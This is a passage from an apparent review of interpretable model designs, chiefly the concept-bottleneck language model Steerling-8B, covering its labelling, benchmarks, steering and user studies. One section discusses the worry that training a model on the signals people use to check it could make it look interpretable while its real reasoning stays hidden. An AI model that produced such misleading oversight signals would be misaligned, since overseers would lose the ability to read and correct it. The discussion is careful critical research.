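With the same amount of compute, these models predicted text better than ordinary transformers, though the largest had only 4 billion weights. To study interpretability, Schug used a four-layer model trained on children's stories and looked for tokens that activated similar sets of neurons. Names formed one group, with pronouns nearby, and "dog" was close to other animals, but the nearest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection with it. The groups suggest that the model reuses neurons in a meaningful way, but Schug did not explain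 individual neurons as Gao and colleagues did.

Ordinary transformers may also be more readable than designers of special architectures assume. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the MLP neurons of existing models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and uses the neurons directly to trace circuits. By contrast, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that dense transformers do not naturally expose interpretable units. It decomposes the weights of the existing model into sparse parts, which avoids having to train a sparse model. Both methods are post-hoc, so neither guarantees in advance that a model will have few connections to read.

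## Can a large language model be built around named concepts?

In a weight-sparse transformer, people still have to work out what each unit means. A concept bottleneck model avoids this because its designers name the units before training. But people write about almost anything, so a language model needs a much longer list of concepts than a bird classifier does.

Earlier designs covered narrow tasks or left some units unnamed. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck generative models, which have named units for a fixed list of concepts and unnamed units for everything else. A penalty discourages the two groups from encoding the same information. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for three datasets of film reviews, business reviews and news. The news concepts included sport and business, which describe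 an article's topic but cannot account for most of its words.

Guide Labs, which Ismail co-founded, has tried to cover general text. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights and more than 33,000 named concepts. The company itself measured all the Steerling-8B results below.

### Where the concept labels come from

Guide Labs (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how it produced the labels:

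1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion weights, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups with similar meanings. Mistral Small scored how coherent each group was, and about 17,000 groups failed.
3. Mistral Small named the remaining groups. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 topics, and Guide Labs added some 130 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and alignment.
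4. A smaller model learned from 2.3 million chunks how to assign these labels, then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

Mistral Small also rated the labels' relevance from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the named concepts 3.50. The smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94, just below 3 ("moderately present"). Human raters scored samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

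Guide Labs showed raters the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks and asked how well several names fitted them. Across 34 concepts, Mistral Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names taken from related concepts 2.72 or 2.08. In an earlier round, people who saw only the words found a recognisable concept in just 55% of cases. Because the study tested the names against lists of words, it does not show whether a unit in the model tracks its name.

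### How a concept contributes to a token

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to fill in randomly masked tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block's tokens in any order.

At each position, ordinary transformer layers produce a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. Most language models multiply this list by a list of weights $W_y$ for each possible token $y$, which gives the token's score, or logit. In Steerling-8B, two small networks first read $h$ and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. One network covers the 33,732 known concepts, and the other covers 101,196 "discovered" concepts that have no labels. Each concept also has a learned vector as long as $h$. The model multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results:

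$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum for the known concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the sum for the discovered ones and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer multiplies $\bar{h}$ by $W_y$, so each logit is a sum of separate contributions. A concept with activation $a$ and vector $v$ contributes $a\,(v \cdot W_y)$.

In an invented example, the lists have only two numbers. The hidden state is (1.7, 1.6), and the token "shares" has the weights (1, 1.5).

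| Part | Activation | Vector | Contribution to "shares" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "investing" | 0.8 | (1, 2) | 0.8 × (1 + 3) = 3.20 |
| Known concept "cookery" | 0.1 | (2, −1) | 0.1 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.05 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Remainder | – | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 |

The logit is 4.10, and "investing" accounts for 78% of it. If a user sets the activation of "investing" to zero and holds everything else fixed, the logit falls to 0.90. However, a concept's contribution affects probabilities only if it differs across tokens. If "investing" added 3.20 to every token's logit, no probability would change.

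In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones contribute at each position. A full explanation of one logit therefore includes up to 160 concepts and a remainder.

### What the remainder changes

An ordinary output layer would give "shares" the same logit, since 1.7 × 1 + 1.6 × 1.5 = 4.10. The remainder contains whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to $h$. Unless someone edits one of them, the finished model's output is exactly what it would be if the output layer were applied directly to $h$. The parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept vectors were random, so the exact sum alone is not evidence that the concepts matter.

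Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier, stricter design with no remainder, in which all information had to pass through the known and discovered concepts. Guide Labs later compared small models with and without the remainder, and kept it because removing it reduced capability too much. To reduce the model's reliance on the remainder, Guide Labs randomly removes some of it during training. In the release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the large model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

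Guide Labs measures how much the concepts contribute by comparing the sizes of the three parts of each logit. In the example, the concepts' share is 3.75 out of 4.10, or 91%. For Steerling-8B, their share averaged 87.6% at the end of training.

This figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it does not measure how much of the output passes through named concepts. The share in the example would still be 91% if the discovered concept supplied nearly all of the 3.75. Training also pushes the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever part of the hidden state the known ones miss, so the discovered concepts could well carry most of the information.

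One published example suggests that single named concepts contribute little. When a user asked about putting all their savings into one stock, the highest-scoring concept for part of the answer was "Risk and Danger", at 0.017, while "Investing and Capital Markets" scored 0.011. Both scores are small, whether they are shares of the total or parts of a logit.

### Tracing the prompt and the training data

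Guide Labs also traces each output to the prompt and to the training data, but neither trace is exact. To trace an output to the prompt, a program gradually moves each token's vector from the mask's vector to its real value and adds up the effects on the output. The mask is a sensible starting point because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. But the vectors in between, such as one halfway from the mask to "stock", do not occur in training.

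Another program searches the training data for chunks that resemble the output. The technical report says that a match shows similarity, not necessarily cause, but the company's announcements describe the matches as the training data that "drove" an output. In one published example, the matches for a sentence about Barack Obama being the 44th US president were passages about Abraham Lincoln.

### Scores against other models

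Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 A100 chips for about 21 days. A second phase added 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks and lists GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, separately.

| Model | All seven | GSM8K | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
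| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

According to Guide Labs, the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of their average. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in the second phase. This rise probably reflects the added mathematics more than the model's design. Most of the other models date from 2023 and 2024, and they were trained on different data, so the table cannot show how much the concepts lower performance.

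A better test is to train similar models with and without the concept module. Guide Labs did this at several sizes, for both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. It concludes that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger.

There is little evidence that the penalty for using concepts stays fixed as models grow. Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the small models with concepts span only a factor of about 31 in compute. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of them, and the study has no model of that size without concepts for comparison.

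The fitted curves are also hard to believe at large scale. For next-token models, they imply that the loss can fall no lower than 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, so the concept models would eventually have the lower loss. Guide Labs attributes their steeper improvement to a distortion in the small models, where the module made up as much as 89% of the weights and much of it was wasted. This distortion also makes it hard to tell whether the penalty for using concepts is fixed or changes with scale. The curve for diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

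### Does interpretability rise with capability?

Guide Labs also claims, based on four measures, that its models become more interpretable as they grow. Concept loss measures how far the activations differ from the labels. Independence loss measures how strongly the known and discovered parts are correlated. Concept contribution is the share described above. Alignment measures how well the tokens that a concept's vector favours most match the concept's name, as rated from 1 to 5 by Mistral Small.

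All four improved with compute in the small models, though the fitted curves explained only 50% to 73% of the variation. The table compares what the curves for diffusion models predicted for Steerling-8B with what Guide Labs measured.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
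| Alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The gains were modest for such a large increase in compute. Based on the same curves, the largest of the small models should have had a contribution of about 0.82 and an alignment of about 3.6.

More training did not always help either. During the first phase of Steerling-8B's training, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell. Concept loss dropped early and then rose slowly, and independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes the rise in independence loss to its training schedules, and the second phase partly reversed it. Ismail and colleagues had also reported that concept detection, which they measured differently, stayed flat as models grew.

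All four measures concern the concept module. A larger model has more layers and neurons before that module, and none of the measures shows whether those are any easier to interpret.

### The objection that the concepts may be for show

After the release, simulus, a user of the online forum LessWrong, objected in *simulus shortform* that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Simulus called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same internal signals that people use to check it. The worry is that training will produce the expected signals without the reasoning they are supposed to indicate.

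The objection is wrong if taken literally, because the activations are part of the sum that produces the output. But it is partly justified, because the remainder can offset a change in the activations. Suppose the small network in the invented example had given "investing" an activation of 0.3 instead of 0.8. The concept would then contribute 1.20 instead of 3.20, and the remainder would supply the missing 2.00, so the explanation would change but the logit would still be 4.10.

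The layers that produce $h$ are also as opaque as in any other transformer. A reader who knows that "investing" contributed 3.20 still cannot tell how the model recognised that the passage was about investing, or whether the hidden state already encoded a particular word. Guide Labs says that it guarantees answers only to specified questions and does not claim to explain every neuron or attention head.

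The activations could suffer from leakage too, as Guide Labs acknowledges. In the first phase, it replaced the predicted activations with the labels at least half the time, so the output layer could not depend too heavily on extra information in the predictions. In the second phase, it gradually stopped doing this so that the model would learn to work without labels, but this also removed the protection against leakage.

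The alignment score is the best evidence against the objection. It was 3.73 out of 5 at the end of the first phase, even though nothing in that phase directly rewarded a concept's vector for favouring matching words. The vector for a concept about publishing, for example, favours "ISBN" and "Penguin". Many of the vectors therefore seem to represent roughly the concepts they are named after.

The activations need a separate check. Guide Labs reports that the activations detect known concepts with an AUROC of 0.962, measured against labels. This is high, but most concepts are rare. A detector with this score might find 90% of the chunks labeled with a concept while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. For a concept that appears in one chunk out of a thousand, that would mean about 110 false alarms for every correct detection.

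### Evidence from steering

In steering, researchers change a concept and record what the model writes. To amplify a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer and all later ones. It does this only at positions that are still masked, which Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says helps preserve the quality of the text.

Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model scored how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

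| Training so far | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First phase | Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First phase | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Both phases | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. Even after the second phase, steering's combined score was no higher than prompting's had been before that phase.

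After the first phase, steering also failed on less frequent concepts. Roughly a third of these never became active, however strongly Guide Labs injected their vectors. A concept's vector and the network that detects the concept are separate parts of the model, and in these cases they evidently did not match. Guide Labs says the model had not been trained with injected vectors. In the second phase, Guide Labs therefore injected them during training and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for producing words typical of it.

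The later results therefore partly show that the model learned what Guide Labs trained it to do, but the steering training does not explain all of the effect. In a shorter comparison, the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244 with this training, while quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139.

Some of the effect of steering is also simple arithmetic. In the invented example, adding twice the "investing" vector to the final hidden state raises the logit of "shares" by 8, regardless of which inputs trigger the activation called "investing". Amplification is therefore good evidence that a vector favours words that fit its name, but much weaker evidence that the model normally uses the concept where the name applies. A more direct test would replace activations with correct values and see whether the predictions improve, as Koh and colleagues did with bird photographs and knee X-rays.

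Suppressing a concept is harder than the formula suggests, because subtracting its contribution raises the logits of words that the concept had discouraged. When Guide Labs subtracted the publishing concept, "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely. Guide Labs now lowers the logits of only the words that the concept favours, and also pushes the hidden states away from the concept. Lowering those logits works much like filtering a list of words, so the model may still express the idea in other words.

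Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies steering to harmful requests from the WildGuard dataset. The company suppressed the concepts involved and overwrote the model's activations with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". The share of requests that produced a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%, which Guide Labs says is a better result than fine-tuning a LLaMA model on 10,000 examples.

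This shows that the activations can control the output. But copying the activations of a refusal would work just as well if none of the concepts had names, so the result is little evidence that the names are right. The published comparison also covers only harmful requests, and someone still has to decide when to apply the override. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

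## Do people understand or use these models better?

Steering experiments test how a model's concepts affect its output, but not whether people benefit from reading those concepts. User studies can measure whether people correctly predict the model's output, notice its errors, make better decisions with its help, or trust it. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. A user who accepts every answer notices no errors and is right 80% of the time. A user who overturns half of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones notices more errors, but is right only $0.75 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 20 = 70$% of the time. Trust can also rise just because an explanation sounds convincing.

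### A clear formula and an unusual apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured several of these outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

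In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output. The formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, was easy to apply. But on ordinary apartments, these participants followed the model no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate on average than the participants' final estimates. People given the clear two-feature model also reported 0.25 points more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

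The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate was far too high, since the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who did not, which is the opposite of what transparency is supposed to achieve. The reported test statistics imply a small difference, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

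Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with participants too busy with the formula to notice the unusual combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made the error harder to correct. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination. The formula again made corrections smaller among participants who didn't see the message, but made no significant difference among those who did.

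The researchers designed this test after seeing from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms. The formula therefore helped the researchers, who studied it in advance, find the model's weak point, but it hindered participants who had to judge one apartment at a time. The experiments involved only laypeople and one kind of model, so professionals who use a model every day might respond differently.

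### Which rules take longest to read

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes rules hard to use. The rules described the meals and medicines that imaginary aliens need, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether changing one input would change the answer. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often terms were repeated, and the number of new concepts (names for combinations of conditions). New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, in all three tasks and for both meals and medicines.

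In an earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), each new concept added about 8 seconds to response times for meals and 5 seconds for medicines. Lage and colleagues had expected that naming a recurring combination of conditions would save time, but in this version people were about 15 seconds faster for meals and 12 seconds faster for medicines when the conditions were written out each time. Harder rules mostly slowed people down and changed their accuracy much less.

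This is a concern for models that build rules out of other rules, because each intermediate rule is a new concept for the reader. It is probably less of a concern when users already know the concepts, as radiologists know bone spurs.

The rules in these experiments had no fixed order. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from rule lists. Falling rule lists may have the same disadvantage, since each rule's meaning depends on the rules above it.

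### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested explanations of image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 people each. They compared two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two kinds of heat map. GradCAM produces its map after training, while BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, so its map is part of the computation. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the names of the classes. These are the results for birds, with the last column covering only pictures that the model had classified correctly:

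| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones with ProtoPNet's explanations, with a gap of about 20 percentage points, but did best with GradCAM's when they had to choose between four options. Building the explanation into the model therefore gave no consistent advantage.

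People also had trouble predicting the output of BagNet, a model designed to make this easy. BagNet chooses the class with the most strongly coloured heat map, so participants only had to compare four maps. They identified its choice 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong.

Participants' ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). This agrees with earlier evidence that patches with similar vectors need not look alike. The tree structure was probably not the problem, since people correctly answered 86.5% of Kim and colleagues' questions about a simple decision tree.

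*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that these tests hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, so people did not see the process the models follow. The objection is reasonable, but the full explanations may be too long to test. ProtoTree had 511 decision nodes, and pilot participants found it so overwhelming that Kim and colleagues asked people to make only the last two decisions.

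Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning how well they had done.

### When real people correct the concepts

Users of a concept bottleneck model can also correct its concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. One study asked 363 people whether emails were fraudulent, and the other asked 342 people which of two sparrow species a picture showed. Each person judged ten items. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of them, and gave it only six concepts. They assigned each person at random to one level of help:

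| Task | No help | Model's answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts that users can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

People who saw concepts, whether fixed or changeable, were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's answer. Those who could change the concepts were only three percentage points more accurate than the model alone. But when the model was wrong in the email task, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

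About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving them out raised accuracy on birds to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the group given the answer alone ($p = 0.049$). This makes the comparison unfair, because the other group still includes people who would not have bothered to change any. Bogani and colleagues accept that motivation may explain part of the gain. They doubt that it explains all of it, because leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference for emails. But motivation might matter more in an unfamiliar task.

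Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between groups, but people who had changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This may be a sensible reaction to seeing the model's mistakes.

### Why simulated corrections look better

Simulations usually show larger gains. Correcting two concepts in Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray model lowered its error by about a quarter. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing every wrong concept with the true label raised cancer-diagnosis AUROC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper describes this as an idealised test and leaves trials with radiologists to future work.

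*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from "human intervention", but a program, not a person, made the corrections by adding the most important concept of the correct class to each image's caption. A real user would have to know the correct class already to do the same.

Real users also have to find the wrong concepts, and they change some of the right ones. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 9% of those it had right. If one of the six concepts is wrong, users would make an average of 0.22 changes to the wrong concept and $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$ changes to the right ones. For birds, the rates were 33% and 5%, so the averages would be 0.33 and 0.25. Some changes to right concepts may have been experiments that the user later reversed, but a simulation with perfect corrections includes no such changes.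 The bird task also had unusually clean concepts, since the researchers chose pictures in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand.

Even accurate corrections may not help if the model weights concepts differently than people do. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology ten pictures of skin lesions and a concept model that was right on seven of them. Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes to the model's concept scores, but only 14 altered its diagnosis. The changes mostly made the scores more accurate but did not generally improve the model's diagnoses. Clinicians who changed scores were right in 78.6% of cases, and the others in 78.0%. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

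The same researchers asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play Blackjack with advice from a concept model. Seeing the concepts improved the players' choices (one-sided $p = 0.042$), but changing the concepts brought no significant further gain. Bogani and colleagues criticise the design because participants had to use a sliding scale to adjust yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card was worth ten.

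Furby and colleagues also cite a more successful case, a system that recommends documents based on concepts. When users edited the concept values, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. Users know their own interests well, so their corrections are probably more reliable here than in diagnosis. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, still call the effectiveness of human corrections an open question.

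### Tests with doctors

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging clinical result, from a network that looks for early eye damage caused by diabetes. Like BagNet, the network adds up evidence from small patches, so it can show doctors which patches contributed most. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and 96% of the regions it highlighted contained damage that eye doctors had marked.

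Six ophthalmologists graded 60 images without help, 60 with the model's answer and its confidence, and 60 with the highlighted patches as well. The researchers report a 17.5% improvement in accuracy for mild disease and about 25% in screening time. Three of the six ophthalmologists co-wrote the paper, so the result would be more convincing with an independent group. The researchers also did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed.

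Laypeople gained little from BagNet's maps in the bird tests. Doctors may do better because they know what damage looks like and can check a highlighted patch, although the images and tasks also differed.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, tested a prototype network for breast ultrasound with nine radiologists and 120 lesions. They report that less experienced radiologists tended to do better with its help and that senior ones became more confident, though greater confidence is useful only if the decisions are right. The radiologists received the model's risk estimate and its explanation together, so the estimate alone might have produced the same benefit.

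Other medical studies collected opinions instead of measuring decisions. For *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one radiologist rated a concept model's reasoning on 20 cases. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated prototypes for breast scans and found the benign ones more clinically acceptable than the malignant ones. Such ratings can reveal nonsensical explanations, but the bird studies suggest people also find explanations of wrong answers convincing.

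### Willingness to use a model, and use in practice

Doctors may also reject an accurate model if its rules conflict with what they know. Wang and Rudin cite a 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues, which found that medical experts were more willing to use monotone rules, in which a factor known to raise the risk never counts as lowering it. A falling rule list does not guarantee this, as the effect of age in the list of bank clients showed. The finding is about whether experts accept rules, and they could accept a rule without making better decisions with it.

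Evidence from routine use is even weaker. Djoumessi and colleagues note that several AI systems for diabetic eye screening have regulatory clearance, but that the most advanced ones are opaque. Their study and the breast ultrasound study used stored images, so neither could measure whether patients were better off.

No controlled study appears to have tested whether people understand or use falling rule lists, interpretable convolutional filters or weight-sparse transformers better than opaque models. Gao and colleagues predicted a sparse transformer's errors, but they had designed the model themselves. For Steerling-8B, people rated the names of concepts but not the explanations that the model provides for its output. Those explanations may be too long. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, while a full explanation of one token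 in Steerling-8B can include 160.
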